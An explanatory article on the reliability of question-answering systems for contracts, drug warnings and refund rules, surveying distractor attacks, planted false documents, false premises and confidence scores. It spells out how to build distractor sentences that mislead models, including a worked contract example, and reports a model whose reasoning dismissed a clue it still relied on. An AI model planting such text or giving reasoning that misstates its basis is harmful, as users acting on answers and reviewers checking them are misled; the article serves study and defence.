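# Question answering in legal, medical and customer service use: reliability requirements and undetected adversarial inputs

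## What is extractive question answering, and where do its errors cost most?

Extractive question answering is the task of answering a question by copying a span, meaning one continuous run of words, from a document. Given a lease and the question "How much notice must the tenant give?", a system might return "two months". Researchers in natural language processing also call the task machine reading comprehension. A familiar example is the featured snippet, the box above some search results that shows what Google describes as "a little piece of a website" that helps answer the question.

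Much of the research relies on one collection of questions, the Stanford Question Answering Dataset, introduced in *SQuAD* (2016). Jia and Liang (2017), in *Adversarial Examples for Evaluating Reading Comprehension Systems*, give its size as 107,785 questions about Wikipedia articles, each paired with one paragraph that is certain to contain the answer. In real use the answer may be missing, as when someone asks about notice in a contract that has no notice clause.

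### From scores to a span

A supply contract has two clauses: "The customer may cancel by written notice within 30 days of a price increase. The customer may dispute an invoice within 90 days of receiving it." Someone asks how long the customer has to cancel after a price increase.

*BERT* (2018), the paper behind a Google language model that many later systems imitated, sets out the usual method. The model takes in the question and the passage as one sequence and turns each word into a vector, a list of numbers that reflects the word in its context. Call the vector of the $i$-th word $T_i$. Training for the task adds only two more vectors, a start vector $S$ and an end vector $E$. The product $S \cdot T_i$ scores word $i$ as the first word of the answer, and $E \cdot T_j$ scores word $j$ as the last. During training, a function called softmax converts the start scores into probabilities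 that sum to one over the passage, does the same for the end scores, and the training procedure raises the probabilities of the correct start and the correct end. To answer a question, the system computes

$$\text{score}(i,j) = S \cdot T_i + E \cdot T_j, \qquad j \ge i$$

and returns the span with the highest sum. The textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) gives the same account, with one small network layer for the starts and a separate one for the ends.

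In an example with invented numbers, the first "within" scores 5.1 as a start and the first "days" scores 4.6 as an end, so "within 30 days" gets 9.7. The same two words in the invoice clause score 4.9 and 4.5, so "within 90 days" gets 9.4. The correct span scores higher by 0.3. These totals only rank the spans in this passage against each other. They don't show whether the contract is still in force or is the right contract.

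Some span always has the highest score, so a system built this way answers every question, including those that the passage cannot answer. A later version of the dataset, SQuAD 2.0, added unanswerable questions. *BERT* treats "no answer" as one more candidate span, which starts and ends at a special marker in front of the text. If $C$ is the marker's vector, the no-answer score is $s_{\text{null}} = S \cdot C + E \cdot C$, and the system returns its best span only when that span scores more than $s_{\text{null}} + \tau$. With a no-answer score of 8.0 and a margin $\tau$ of 1.0, the system returns the span that scored 9.7 above. With a margin of 2.0, it returns no answer. The *BERT* team chose the margin that gave the best score on the benchmark, which gives zero both for answering an unanswerable question and for not answering an answerable one. Those two mistakes are not equally bad on a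 hospital ward, so whoever installs the system there has a reason to reset the margin.

In use, nobody gives the system the right paragraph, so a search component first ranks the available documents and passes the best match to the span model. An error in this search carries into the answer. For example, the system can pick the right span from a contract that the parties replaced two years ago.

Retrieval-augmented generation keeps the search step but replaces the span model with a language model that writes the answer. *HandsOnAid* (2026) describes an offline first-aid assistant that works this way. The program fetches a stored first-aid question and answer, puts them in a labelled block between the instructions and the user's question, and gives the whole text to the model. It skips retrieval for seven topics where the stored collection has gaps, including infant choking and opioid overdose.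 One configuration also runs a safety check on the written answer and replaces it with a fixed message if it fails. Unlike a span model, such a system can combine passages and word the answer for the reader, but it can also produce a dose that appears in none of its documents.

The two overlap, because a language model can also do extraction. *BOS Summary* (2026) tests language models on QuAC, a set of extractive questions in dialogue form, and takes whatever follows "Answer:" as the span.

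### How researchers score the answers

Two scores dominate. Exact match is 1 if the span equals a reference answer that a person has marked, and 0 otherwise. F1 measures how far the words overlap. Before computing either, the scoring program ignores punctuation and the articles "a", "an" and "the". Precision $P$ is the share of the span's words that also occur in the reference, recall $R$ is the share of the reference's words that also occur in the span, and

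$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P+R} = \frac{2 \times \text{shared words}}{\text{words in span} + \text{words in reference}}$$

When a question has several reference answers, the model's best score among them counts. *BOS Summary* still uses both measures. If at least half of the human annotators found a question unanswerable, a model gets credit only for abstaining.

Suppose the system returns "within 90 days" where the reference answer is "within 30 days". Two of the three words match, so F1 is 0.67 even though the deadline is wrong. A harmless mismatch can get the same score. *SQuAD* measured human performance by scoring one person's answers against other people's, which gave 77.0% exact match and 86.8% F1. Most of the mismatches came from inessential words, as in "monsoon trough" against "movement of the monsoon trough". Without the article, those answers have two and four words and share two, so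 F1 is again 0.67. Exact match is zero for both pairs. Neither score therefore distinguishes a trivial difference in phrasing from a wrong deadline.

F1 also ignores word order because it treats each answer as a bag of words, as *A Survey on Machine Reading Comprehension* (2020) explains. "The landlord pays the tenant" and "the tenant pays the landlord" therefore get a perfect score when compared. *Tomayto, Tomahto. Beyond Token-level Answer Equivalence for Question Answering Evaluation* (2022) notes that evaluators commonly remove stop words (very frequent words with little content) before scoring. Many stop-word lists include "do" and "not", so evaluators using those lists would count "give amoxicillin" as an exact match for "do not give amoxicillin".

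Benchmarks then report the average over thousands of questions, which hides the problem further. A system that got the number wrong in all of a hundred notice clauses would still average 67. The best *BERT* system already reached an F1 of 93.2 on the first version of SQuAD, against 91.2 for people. SQuAD 2.0, which adds unanswerable questions, was harder. A single *BERT* model scored 91.8 on the first version and 83.1 on SQuAD 2.0, while the human score fell only to 89.5. That gap has since closed, and Wu, Schlegel and Batista-Navarro (2025), in *Pay Attention to Real World Perturbations!*, call the performance of such models on SQuAD superhuman.

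For conversational language models, Wu and colleagues replace F1 with inclusion match because the models' replies contain many words that the reference lacks. Inclusion match counts a reply as correct if it contains a reference answer anywhere. This is more lenient, but it can miss errors in the rest of the reply. For example, a reply that gives "within 30 days" for cancelling and then wrongly advises the customer to wait would pass.

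### A contract, a drug warning and a refund rule

The supply contract above is the first of three cases that represent these uses. A contracts manager, or a lawyer advising one, relies on the answer. If the manager trusts "within 90 days" and sends the notice on day 60, the company loses its right to cancel and pays the higher price for the rest of the term. If a law firm gave the advice, the client may want the firm to repay the money. The company discovers the mistake when the supplier refuses the notice, by which time it is too late to send a valid one.

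In medicine, the source text might be a line in a treatment guideline, such as "Do not give amoxicillin to patients with a penicillin allergy." The same warning may appear in a patient's record as a short note about an earlier reaction. A nurse or doctor asks in a hurry, and a wrong answer can injure or kill someone who never saw the question. Patients ask as well. In *The Accuracy and Completeness of Drug Information in Google Snippet Blocks*, Nguyen (2021) noted that consumers commonly turn to the internet for immediate drug information, and examined what Google's answer boxes gave them.

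Then there is a shop's help page: "Customers may return any item for a full refund within 60 days, except items bought in a sale." The customer relies on the answer, or a call-centre agent who reads it out. A single error costs about as much as a jacket. But the system gives the same answer to everyone who asks the same thing, and the company may have to stand by it. Bender (2024), in *Meaning making with artificial interlocutors and risks of language technology*, lists a case from February 2024 in which Air Canada had to honour a bereavement-fare policy that its chatbot had output. (She files it under generated text, so it was not a misjudged quotation.)

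A single error about the drug warning does more harm than one in any of the other cases. As with the contract, the person acts on the answer before anyone can correct it, whereas a shop can usually refund the money later.

### How an exact quotation misleads

Quotation is less safe in all three settings than it looks, but it does have two advantages. A span model cannot invent a drug or a deadline that the passage lacks, and the reader can find the quoted words in the source.

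Each example sentence becomes misleading if a system cuts it in the wrong place. "Give amoxicillin" is a verbatim quotation from the guideline. "Within 60 days" is also verbatim, from the help page, but it is false for someone who bought a coat in the sale. The refund error is the bigger problem for a developer because the annotator may well have marked "within 60 days" as the reference answer too, in which case the clipped answer gets full marks on both scores. Wu and colleagues point out that span models learn to output the shortest continuous span on SQuAD-style tests, so training that improves benchmark scores can also teach a system to leave out the exception.

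Extractive systems can easily lose headings because headings often stand far from the text they govern. *First Aid for Seizures*, from the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, lists things to avoid when someone has a seizure, such as holding the person down or putting anything in their mouth. Every item has its own "Don't", so any one of them keeps its meaning when extracted alone. If "Do not" appeared only in a heading above the list, a system that copied only the items would recommend each of these actions.

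The best measurements of the general problem come from summarisation, a related task. Zhang, Wan and Bansal (2022), in *Extractive is not Faithful*, had people check 1,600 summaries that 16 systems had assembled from sentences, or parts of sentences, in 100 news articles. They found at least one problem in 30.3% of the summaries. One summary of a story about Mount Everest put "More than 200 climbers have died" directly before "to clean up the trash", although the climbers had died trying to reach the summit. Most of the problems were milder. Pronouns or phrases had no clear referent in 15.4% of the summaries and referred to the wrong thing in 3.9%, and 1.1% had false connections between sentences.

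The 30% figure should not be applied to question answering, because the Everest error needs two fragments side by side and a span is only one. Missing context is still a problem, since a span can begin with "they" or "in that case" as easily as a summary can. The two systems built to maximise word overlap with a reference summary had the most problems of the sixteen, while simply copying an article's first three sentences produced the fewest. That finding also applies to question answering, because F1 measures word overlap too.

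Birkun and Gautam (2023), in *Dr. Google’s Advice on First Aid*, compared first-aid advice in Google's answer boxes, and the pages it came from, with international Red Cross guidelines. Ten searches in December 2022 and January 2023 on what to do about bleeding, chest pain, choking, seizures and a person who is not breathing produced 27 distinct answers with first-aid instructions for adults. Only three answers told the reader to call an ambulance, and all three gave the American number although the search region was the United Kingdom, whereas 22 of the 27 source pages gave an emergency number. Eighteen answers included advice that contradicted the guidelines or suited only trained helpers, such as applying a tourniquet.

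This is a small sample from one search engine, and the source pages also had faults, so bad extraction can't explain all the errors in the answers. Across bleeding, chest pain and the other conditions, an average of 16.7% to 47.6% of sources gave a recommended instruction in full, compared with 0% to 19.5% of extracted answers. Birkun and Gautam think this is probably because the algorithm extracts only the passage that most resembles the query.

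Sometimes an extracted answer omits a condition on who it applies to. According to UW News' *Preserving context and user intent in the future of web search* (2022), the linguist Emily Bender searched for a 24-hour advice nurse for a friend in March 2020 and passed on a University of Washington number shown in a snippet. The friend was not on a compatible medical plan, and after a long wait reached a nurse who could not help. Bender's later analysis distinguishes what the university claimed on its page, which included the eligibility condition, from Google's claim that this number answered her question. Checking the quotation against the page tests only the university's claim.

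### Adversarial inputs and undetected errors

An adversarial input is text that someone has chosen or written to make the system give a wrong answer. It can be a distractor, which is added text that resembles an answer but leaves the correct one unchanged, so a careful person who reads the whole paragraph still gets it right. Jia and Liang misled sixteen published systems by adding a sentence of this kind. An adversarial input can also be a false document, which misleads human readers too. Pickr's *Australian sites part of a misinformation effort breaking search* describes pages with false claims about Australian road law that ranked above the Queensland Government's own page in Google's results, one of them in the featured snippet. Google told Pickr that it was rolling out fixes. A snippet can quote such a page exactly and link to it correctly, and still be false. Even ordinary revisions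 can cause errors. Wu and colleagues found that revisions to Wikipedia articles turn some correct answers into wrong ones, though the average loss was small.

An undetected error is a wrong answer that passes every automatic and human check and reaches the person who acts on it. The rate of undetected errors is what matters to the contracts manager or the nurse, and it can differ a great deal from the error rate on a benchmark. Suppose a system answers 1,000 questions and gets 50 wrong. An automatic check stops 20 of those, and a reviewer catches 24 of the remaining 30, so six get through. This result depends on the reviewer catching errors that the automatic check misses. A misleading quotation can easily pass both, because the obvious check for software and reviewer alike is to look for the words in the source. For example, a reviewer who searches the help page for "within 60 days" will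 find the phrase even though the answer is wrong.

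## How does misleading text change the answer?

By 2017 the best system on SQuAD was within seven F1 points of human performance, but Jia and Liang doubted that such systems understood much of what they read. A system can do well on SQuAD by finding the part of the paragraph that shares the most words with the question and returning a phrase of the right type from it, such as a date for a "when" question. To test how much published systems relied on this, Jia and Liang added a one-sentence distractor to the end of each paragraph.

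### Building a distractor

The main method, AddSent, starts from the question. Given "What ABC division handles domestic television distribution?", a program replaces some words with others that differ in meaning, so "ABC" becomes "NBC" and "domestic" becomes "foreign". It then takes a fake answer, here "Central Park", from a fixed list with one entry for each of 26 answer types. About fifty hand-written rules combine the altered question and the fake answer into a statement: "The NBC division of Central Park handles foreign television distribution." Five paid online workers each correct the grammar, and three others discard any version that is ungrammatical or contradicts the correct answer. The program tries the remaining versions on the system under test and keeps the one that produces the worst answer.

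A variant, AddOneSent, adds one of the remaining sentences at random, without first testing them on the system. It needs no access to the system and assumes only that the system matches words.

The recipe also works on the supply contract, whose first clause lets the customer "cancel by written notice within 30 days of a price increase". The manager asks, "How long does the customer have to cancel after a price increase?" Replacing the customer with a distributor and 30 with 45 gives "The distributor has 45 days to cancel after a price increase." A real contract could contain this sentence, perhaps in a schedule about resale, and a careful reader would still answer 30 days. But it repeats six consecutive words of the question ("to cancel after a price increase"), while the real clause repeats at most three. If "within 30 days" scores 9.7, as in the earlier example, the system returns the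 distributor's deadline as soon as "45 days" scores 9.8. The no-answer option does not help, because a wrong span with a higher score clears the margin more easily.

### Results for systems and for people

Jia and Liang ran AddSent on 1,000 randomly chosen SQuAD examples. Across sixteen published systems, average F1 fell from 75.4 to 36.4, and no system scored above 47. Combining several copies of a model, a common way to raise benchmark scores, did not protect against the attack. The combined version of the BiDAF system scored 4.5 points higher than the single version on the original examples but 0.1 lower under AddSent. In the four systems that Jia and Liang examined most closely, 96.6% of the new errors were spans from the added sentence.

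People coped much better than the systems. On AddOneSent, which counts one version of each question, human F1 fell by 3.4 points, while the sixteen systems' average, calculated from published figures, fell by about 29 points, from 75.4 to 46.6. Human F1 fell further on AddSent, by 13.1 points, from 92.6 to 79.5, but much of that fall comes from the test's design. AddSent counts the worst result out of up to five versions of a question, and if five groups of people answer the same question, at least one is likely to make a mistake. Only 27.3% of the new human errors came from the added sentence.

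A cruder attack, AddAny, lowered scores even further. Jia and Liang had a program search for ten words, grammatical or not, that would lower a system's score as far as possible. The resulting gibberish, full of words from the question, cut average F1 on four systems to 6.7. The program had to query each system many times and read its probabilities, and the gibberish was much less effective on other systems. Ten words tuned to one system cut its F1 to 7.6 but left the other three between 54 and 61. Grammatical sentences tuned to the same system cut its F1 to 27.3 and the others to between 33 and 40. An attacker can therefore develop grammatical distractors on one system and use them on another. Someone skimming the document is also less likely to notice them than a string of unconnected words.

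(Retraining a system on such sentences protected it against little except the same recipe.)

### Overstability

Jia and Liang call the reading systems' fault overstability, meaning that the systems fail to react to a difference that matters. For example, "Tesla moved to the city of Chicago in 1880" and "Tadakatsu moved to the city of Chicago in 1881" use nearly the same words but describe different events. Earlier work on image recognition had found the reverse problem, which Jia and Liang call oversensitivity. A change to a photograph that no person could see was enough to change the label a system gave it.

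Training an image classifier to ignore small changes can make it more robust. The same training would make a model that answers questions about contracts less accurate, because a change as small as "30" for "90" or "distributor" for "customer" can alter what a contract means.

Because of overstability, a question that spells out its conditions, as a careful lawyer's would, is more exposed to this attack than a short one. Jia and Liang compared the questions that each system still got right under attack with those that it now got wrong. For the combined BiDAF system, 32.7% of the first group had eight words or fewer, against 11.8% of the second. Each distractor changes at least one word of the question, which may remove most of its resemblance to a short question but leaves many words matching a long one. Repeating the document's wording seems to help. Of the questions that the system still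 got right, 41.5% shared a run of four words with the original paragraph, compared with 21.0% of the failures.

### When the question changes and the answer does not

The contract has no rule for cancelling after a price *cut*, but if the manager asks how long the customer has to do so, a system that matches words may well return "within 30 days" again. Welbl and colleagues studied this fault in 2020 under the name undersensitivity. It looks like the opposite of the distractor problem, because the answer stays the same when it should change, but the cause is much the same. The system treats two different things as one because they share words. Undersensitivity may also be the more common problem in an office, since a slip in the question can cause it without any planted text.

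SQuAD 2.0 offers some training against misleading text. Paid workers wrote its unanswerable questions to look like answerable ones, so a model has to notice small differences to score well. *The Impacts of Unanswerable Questions on the Robustness of Machine Reading Comprehension* (Tran, Do and colleagues, 2023) tests whether this training also protects against distractors. The study used an attack much like AddOneSent on BERT and two of its successors, RoBERTa and SpanBERT. When trained on the first version of SQuAD, the three models lost 21.0 to 24.6 points under attack and ended with scores of 63.8 to 70.5. These scores were well above those of the 2017 systems, mainly because the newer models started higher.

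Models trained on SQuAD 2.0 lost about as much under attack as models without that training, 23.2 to 26.8 points on answerable questions, but they made different errors. Without the extra training, the attack turned 24.5% to 28.7% of all answers from right to wrong. With it, only 8.0% to 10.9% became wrong spans, and another 14.7% to 20.5% changed from correct to "unanswerable". When Tran and colleagues removed the option to decline, the same models lost only 15.5 to 18.9 points. The training had taught them to reject many of the false spans, but they often ranked "no answer" above the correct span.

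Whether declining to answer is better than answering wrongly depends on the user. A contracts manager who gets no answer will probably open the contract, which is much better than acting on the wrong deadline. A shop would pay for many unnecessary customer calls. On a hospital ward, a refusal can hide a warning as effectively as a wrong answer. Someone who wanted a clause or a warning to go unread could add a sentence that makes the system decline to answer, and nobody would see a false statement to report.

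In a test closer to real use, the same study by Tran and colleagues took models trained on SQuAD's Wikipedia questions and tried them on five other collections. The attack did the most damage on Natural Questions, which consists of queries from search logs. Average F1 there fell from 60.6 to 27.6 for models without the extra training, and from 59.8 to 32.3 for models that had it and were not allowed to decline. People who type a query into a search box haven't seen the passage and so don't borrow its wording, which may make models more likely to choose a distractor built from the query over the correct answer.

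### Ordinary edits

All of these attacks use text written to cause errors. Wu and colleagues instead tested the effect of ordinary edits by replacing the passages in existing tests with later versions from Wikipedia's edit history. They kept only questions whose marked answer still appeared in the new version. Across sixteen span models, the largest overall drop in F1 was 1.5% relative to the model's starting score, and no model lost more than 3.06% on answerable questions alone. These direct tests of span selection suggest that routine rewording is a small problem for it on average.

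Wu and colleagues compared 384 cases in which at least one model went from right to wrong after an edit with 384 that every model got right before and after the edit. The type of edit made no clear difference. Improvements to the prose caused errors, and vandalism sometimes helped. The location of the edit did seem to matter. For answerable questions, the sentence containing the answer was unchanged in 34.5% of the cases where a model went wrong, compared with 71.5% of those where every model stayed right. Human checkers examined 210 of the edited passages that had caused errors and judged that a reader could still find the correct answer in 86% of them.

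A firm that keeps its contracts or guidelines in a searchable collection can take a simple precaution by retesting the questions that rely on a clause whenever someone edits it.

Language models made some of the same errors. Wu and colleagues collected questions on which edits had misled the span models and gave them to other systems. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, lost 7.8% of its score on one set and 6.2% on the other. Because the questions were chosen for earlier failures, these losses are weak evidence of how often edits cause errors in general. The questions from DROP, a test that requires counting and arithmetic over a passage, were not chosen this way, and thirteen smaller language models lost 22% on average. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that the models may have seen the test material in training, which could make the original passages easier than the edited ones and explain some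 of that loss.

### One irrelevant sentence in a medical case

The largest recent drops in accuracy from a single harmless sentence come from medicine. *EXCISE* (Hong, Son and colleagues, 2026) uses MedQA, a set of four-option exam questions that each begin with a short case history. In one example, the correct answer is "smudge cells", one of several possible findings in a blood sample. When the sentence "The patient's aunt mentioned that her parrot has teardrop-shaped feathers." was added, Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model, changed its answer to "teardrop cells".

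Hong and colleagues' test set, MEDQA-TD, contains two kinds of distractor. One gives a medical detail about somebody other than the patient, and the other uses a medical term in a joke or a metaphor. A larger language model, GPT-OSS-120B, wrote eight candidates of each kind for every wrong option. From the candidates that passed a screening, Hong and colleagues kept the one that most strongly shifted the same model towards a wrong answer over the right one. Two doctoral students at a medical school checked 100 of the finished questions, and neither thought any added sentence changed the correct answer.

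Nine open-weight models, whose files anyone can download, lost between 19 and 32 percentage points of accuracy on each kind of distractor. Qwen3-8B did worst, with average accuracy falling from 63.4% to 33.7%, compared with 25% for guessing. Neither medical training nor step-by-step reasoning prevented the loss. MedGemma-27B, a medical model, fell from 73.3% to 51.9%, and Qwen3-8B in its reasoning mode fell from 77.5% to 57.0%. With the added sentence, the models chose the wrong option it was written to support 2.4 to 3.6 times as often as before.

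These numbers come from a stress test that gives each question the most damaging of up to 24 candidate sentences of its kind. The tested models were not used to choose the sentences, which makes the result more convincing, but a stray remark in a real patient record would seldom be as distracting. MedDistractQA, an older set with the same two kinds of sentence, lowered the nine models' scores by between 7 and 13 points on average. That drop is probably the better guide to the effect of a stray remark, although people wrote those sentences to distract too.

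An irrelevant sentence can also push a model towards the right answer. Without any added sentence, four models average about 65% accuracy. In a further experiment, their accuracy was 40.8% when an irrelevant sentence pointed to a wrong option and 78.5% when it pointed to the correct one. A hospital that tests a model on its own notes could therefore overestimate the model's accuracy if irrelevant remarks in the notes point to the correct answers.

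### Removing the sentence's influence

Telling the models to ignore irrelevant information barely changed their accuracy on MEDQA-TD, which fell by at most half a point. In the parrot example, Llama-3.1-8B labelled the parrot a red herring in its written reasoning but still used it as a clue and chose teardrop cells. That reasoning would have given a reader grounds to trust the answer.

Hong and colleagues therefore intervene inside the model. Language models use attention, a mechanism by which each position in the text draws on earlier ones. The researchers' method, also called EXCISE, can block a sentence by stopping all later positions from drawing on it. It is difficult to know which sentence to block.

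The method first measures how much the current answer depends on each sentence. Let $o_1$ and $o_2$ be the model's first and second choices, with scores $\ell_{o_1}$ and $\ell_{o_2}$, and let $m = \ell_{o_1} - \ell_{o_2}$ be the lead of the first. The program blocks sentence $i$, reads the new scores $\ell^{(i)}$ and computes

$$a_i = m - \left(\ell^{(i)}_{o_1} - \ell^{(i)}_{o_2}\right)$$

Suppose, using invented numbers, that teardrop cells lead smudge cells by 1.2. Blocking the parrot sentence makes them trail by 0.8, a change of $1.2 - (-0.8) = 2.0$. Blocking a sentence about the patient's age only reduces the lead to 1.0, a change of 0.2. The answer therefore depends most on the parrot sentence.

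In an ordinary case history, however, the most influential sentence is often the key clinical finding, and blocking it would ruin a good answer. So there is a second check. The program runs the model on the sentence alone and on the rest of the case alone, and computes a similarity $c_i$ between the two internal representations. It then compares that value with the average $\bar{c}_{-i}$ and standard deviation $\sigma_{-i}$ for the other sentences:

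$$d_i = -\frac{c_i - \bar{c}_{-i}}{\sigma_{-i}}$$

A value of 2 means that the sentence fits the case two standard deviations less well than its neighbours do. EXCISE blocks the most influential sentence only if its $d_i$ exceeds a threshold. The check works because the distractor usually stands out on this measure even when the model follows it. The distractor was the worst-fitting sentence in 78% to 93% of the questions where it had changed the model's answer from right to wrong.

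On the three models tested, EXCISE raised accuracy on MEDQA-TD by 16.7 to 22.8 points and lowered it by 1.5 to 2.1 points on the same questions without distractors. Without EXCISE's second check, the loss on those clean questions grew to between 7.9 and 10.2 points. On a different set of clean medical questions, the effect varied more across models, with one gaining 0.4 points and another losing 4.0.

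Whether the exchange is worthwhile depends on how often distractors occur. If a share $p$ of questions contain one, and the method gains $g$ points on those and loses $c$ on the rest, then overall accuracy improves only when

$$p > \frac{c}{g + c}$$

Based on the MEDQA-TD figures, the break-even share is about 7% for two of the models and 11% for the third. It is higher on MedDistractQA, between 13% and 30%, because the gains are smaller. A clinic whose notes rarely contain such remarks would lose accuracy by using the method. This calculation also counts all errors as equally harmful, though clinics would consider some more harmful than others.

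The method also needs access to the model's internals, so a customer who rents a model over the internet can't apply it. It takes about 25 passes through the model for each question, and it does nothing against false medical statements. Hong and colleagues warn against using it for patient care without clinical evaluation.

These results are all for multiple-choice questions, and the percentages don't apply to span selection. A span model can only return words from the text, so there is no list of options that a stray remark could refer to. Shared vocabulary can still draw the model toward a wrong answer, an effect Jia and Liang had already measured for spans. The first step of EXCISE could in principle work on start and end scores as well as on options, but Hong and colleagues did not try it.

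### False documents in the search results

A distractor leaves the correct answer in the text, but if the search step fetches only a false document, there is no correct answer to find. Amirshahi, Bigdeli and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Retrieval-Augmented Generation to Adversarial Evidence*, measured what language models do in this case. They took 22 questions about COVID-19 treatments and 27 about other treatments from two public test collections, in which human assessors had marked documents as helpful or harmful. They also used false documents written by a language model. One kind inverts the facts in a helpful document. Another, called "Liar", is written from only the question and the wrong answer it is meant to support.

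Each of six models received a question with either one document or none. A separate model, Gemini 2.0 Flash, judged whether each reply agreed with the accepted medical answer. The table gives the percentage of replies that agreed, for the two strongest models on neutrally worded questions.

| Document supplied | GPT-4.1, general health | GPT-5, general health | GPT-4.1, COVID-19 | GPT-5, COVID-19 |
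|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 88.9 | 81.6 | 86.3 | 86.3 |
| Helpful | 98.2 | 98.7 | 95.3 | 94.8 |
| Harmful, from the web | 37.7 | 43.4 | 70.3 | 80.2 |
| Helpful document with facts inverted | 34.5 | 37.1 | 78.8 | 82.9 |
| "Liar" | 4.4 | 2.6 | 19.2 | 31.1 |

GPT-5, which was new when the study appeared, did no better than GPT-4.1 on general health questions when given the worst documents. It gave the accepted answer about four times in five without any document, but almost never with one "Liar" document. So the model could often answer correctly but followed the text it was given instead. Retrieval-augmented generation is partly meant to make a model follow a source such as the hospital's guideline rather than what it learned in training, but the model follows a bad document nearly as readily.

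The models did better on the COVID-19 questions. Amirshahi and colleagues suggest that developers trained them harder against misinformation about the pandemic than against other health misinformation, such as claims about treating warts with duct tape. That may be right, but the two collections also draw on different material, one on news articles and the other on general web pages, and with 22 and 27 questions the comparison is rough.

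Adding a helpful document to a misleading one improved accuracy, but replies could still be mostly wrong. When GPT-4.1 answered general health questions whose wording already leaned towards the truth, only 1.7% of its replies were correct if it saw a "Liar" document alone. Adding a helpful document raised this to 39.1% if it came before the "Liar" document and 45.0% if it came after. With eight helpful passages and two false ones, accuracy was often 100%. With two helpful passages and eight "Liar" ones, it fell to about 4%.

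In another test, a standard ranking program chose the top ten passages for each question from the whole collection. More than nine in ten of its choices were adversarial, and GPT-4.1 answered only 13.0% of the neutral general health questions correctly. This result doesn't apply to every search-based assistant, because the collection held six adversarial documents for every helpful one, and nearly four-fifths of all its documents were adversarial. A law firm's document store or a hospital's set of guidelines would have a much smaller share. The open web might come closer on an obscure topic that only a few pages discuss.

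An attacker on the open web must get a document fetched and make its content persuasive. Amirshahi and colleagues describe earlier attacks that got documents fetched by pasting the user's question into them, which both filters and people can spot. More natural text can also rank well, as the false pages about Australian road law did in Google's results. If a retrieval-augmented assistant's search step fetched such a page and nothing better, the page would correspond to the single bad document in these experiments.

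The result applies even more strongly to span selection, because a span model compares the question with the passage and has no stored medical knowledge to check the passage against. Given only a false document, it can either quote the falsehood or return no answer. GPT-5's score of 80.2% on harmful COVID-19 pages shows a kind of resistance that a span model lacks, so some protection has to come from controlling which documents enter the collection.

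### False premises in the question

The misleading text can also come from the person asking. Amirshahi and colleagues varied the wording of their questions ("My doctor told me that...") so that some suggested the user believed something true and others something false. Without a document, GPT-4.1 agreed with the accepted answer on 92.5% of general health questions when the user's assumption was correct and 66.7% when it was wrong. With a helpful document, these figures rose to 97.4% and 93.0%, closing most of the gap. This is a good reason to use retrieval, as long as the documents are sound.

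*AdversaRiskQA* (Szelestey, Snelders and colleagues, 2026) tested false premises more systematically and included law. Its 200 health questions, 100 finance questions and 100 law questions each open with "As we know", followed by a confident falsehood. The law questions are based on answers from Law Stack Exchange, a public question site. A model passed if its reply would let a reader see that the premise was false. GPT-5 passed 90.2% of the time on average, with 94% on basic law questions and 92% on advanced ones. The five open models averaged between 69.3% and 78.2%. Some of their failures were technical, such as empty replies or a repeated prompt. On questions where every model produced a usable reply, the best open model, Qwen3-Next-80B, passed 94.7% of the time.

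A model passes an item only if it corrects the false premise, even when the question can be answered without doing so. One item states that police may demand identification from anyone without a reason, and then asks who authorises a search warrant. A model that correctly answers "a judge" but says nothing about identification fails. Five of the six models failed that item. Szelestey and colleagues also counted the correct facts in replies from one model, Qwen3-30B, and found almost the same average with false premises (7.70) as without (7.65). In that model at least, false premises did harm mostly by going uncorrected, and did not make the rest of the reply worse.

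An uncorrected premise can still cause harm. A user might learn something true about warrants but still wrongly believe that the police need no reason to stop someone in the street. However, the questions test general legal knowledge, and the models had no statute or contract to read, so GPT-5's score gives little indication of how it would handle a false premise about a particular clause.

A span model is at a greater disadvantage than any of these systems because it cannot point out a false premise. Suppose the contracts manager asks, "Since the customer can cancel at any time after a price increase, what form must the cancellation take?" The clause says that the customer may cancel "by written notice within 30 days of a price increase". A span model would probably return "written notice", which is correct and quoted exactly, so it would get full marks on both scores. The manager, still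 unaware of the deadline, then sends a written notice on day 60, which is 30 days too late.

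## Do confidence scores reveal wrong answers?

A system that sometimes answers wrongly might use confidence scores to withhold those answers. For each question, it produces an answer and a confidence $c$. It gives the answer if $c$ reaches a threshold $\gamma$ set in advance, and otherwise it abstains. Abstaining means that the system's own answer is likely to be wrong, unlike the no-answer option of SQuAD 2.0 models, which means that the passage doesn't contain an answer.

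Coverage and selective risk describe the result:

$$\text{coverage} = \frac{\text{questions answered}}{\text{all questions}}, \qquad \text{selective risk} = \frac{\text{wrong answers given}}{\text{questions answered}}$$

A system that receives 1,000 questions, answers 800 and gets 16 of those wrong has a coverage of 80% and a selective risk of 16/800, or 2%. Lowering the confidence threshold for answering raises coverage and usually raises the risk too. The risk-coverage curve plots risk against coverage for every possible threshold. The area under it is the average risk across all levels of coverage, so a smaller area is better.

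Now suppose someone adds misleading sentences to some of the documents, and 40 of the 784 right answers become wrong without losing confidence. The system still answers 800 questions, so coverage stays at 80%, but 56 answers are wrong and selective risk is 7%. An operator can read coverage from the system's log but not selective risk, because measuring risk requires knowing the right answers. A stricter confidence threshold can increase the risk. If it cuts the answers to 500 and removes 12 of the 16 ordinary errors but none of the 40 new ones, the risk rises to 44/500, or 8.8%.

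### When a wrong span gets a high probability

The usual confidence score for a span model is the probability of its best span, known as MaxProb. Softmax computes it by raising $e$ to each span's score and dividing by the sum of the results. In the supply contract with the added sentence about the distributor, if "within 30 days" scores 9.7, "45 days" scores 9.8 and no other span comes close, the wrong answer has a probability of 52%, and almost any threshold would reject it. If "45 days" scores 12.7, its probability is 95%. If the search step has fetched a false document that lacks the correct clause, there may be no other span with a similar score, and the false span's probability can approach 100%. MaxProb depends on how far the best span outscores the others in the same text, so it misses a false clause that outscores them by a wide margin.

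Confidence is calibrated when it matches how often the answers are right, so 80% of the answers given with 80% confidence should be correct. Abstention instead requires right answers to have higher confidence than wrong ones. A system that gave 99% to every right answer and 98% to every wrong one would be badly calibrated but perfect for abstention. A system that gave 80% to every answer and was right 80% of the time would be calibrated, but its scores would not help it decide which answers to withhold.

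The two are connected, though. Heng and Soh (2025), in *Know When to Abstain*, use a classical result in statistics, the Neyman–Pearson lemma, to work out the best possible score for abstention. Let $p_c(x)$ be the density of an input $x$ among the questions that the model gets right, and $p_w(x)$ its density among those it gets wrong. Of all rules that reject the same share of right answers, a threshold on $p_c(x)/p_w(x)$ lets through the fewest wrong ones. If the top probability $d$ equals the true chance of being right for every single input, then

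$$\frac{p_c(x)}{p_w(x)} = \frac{d}{1-d} \times \text{a constant}$$

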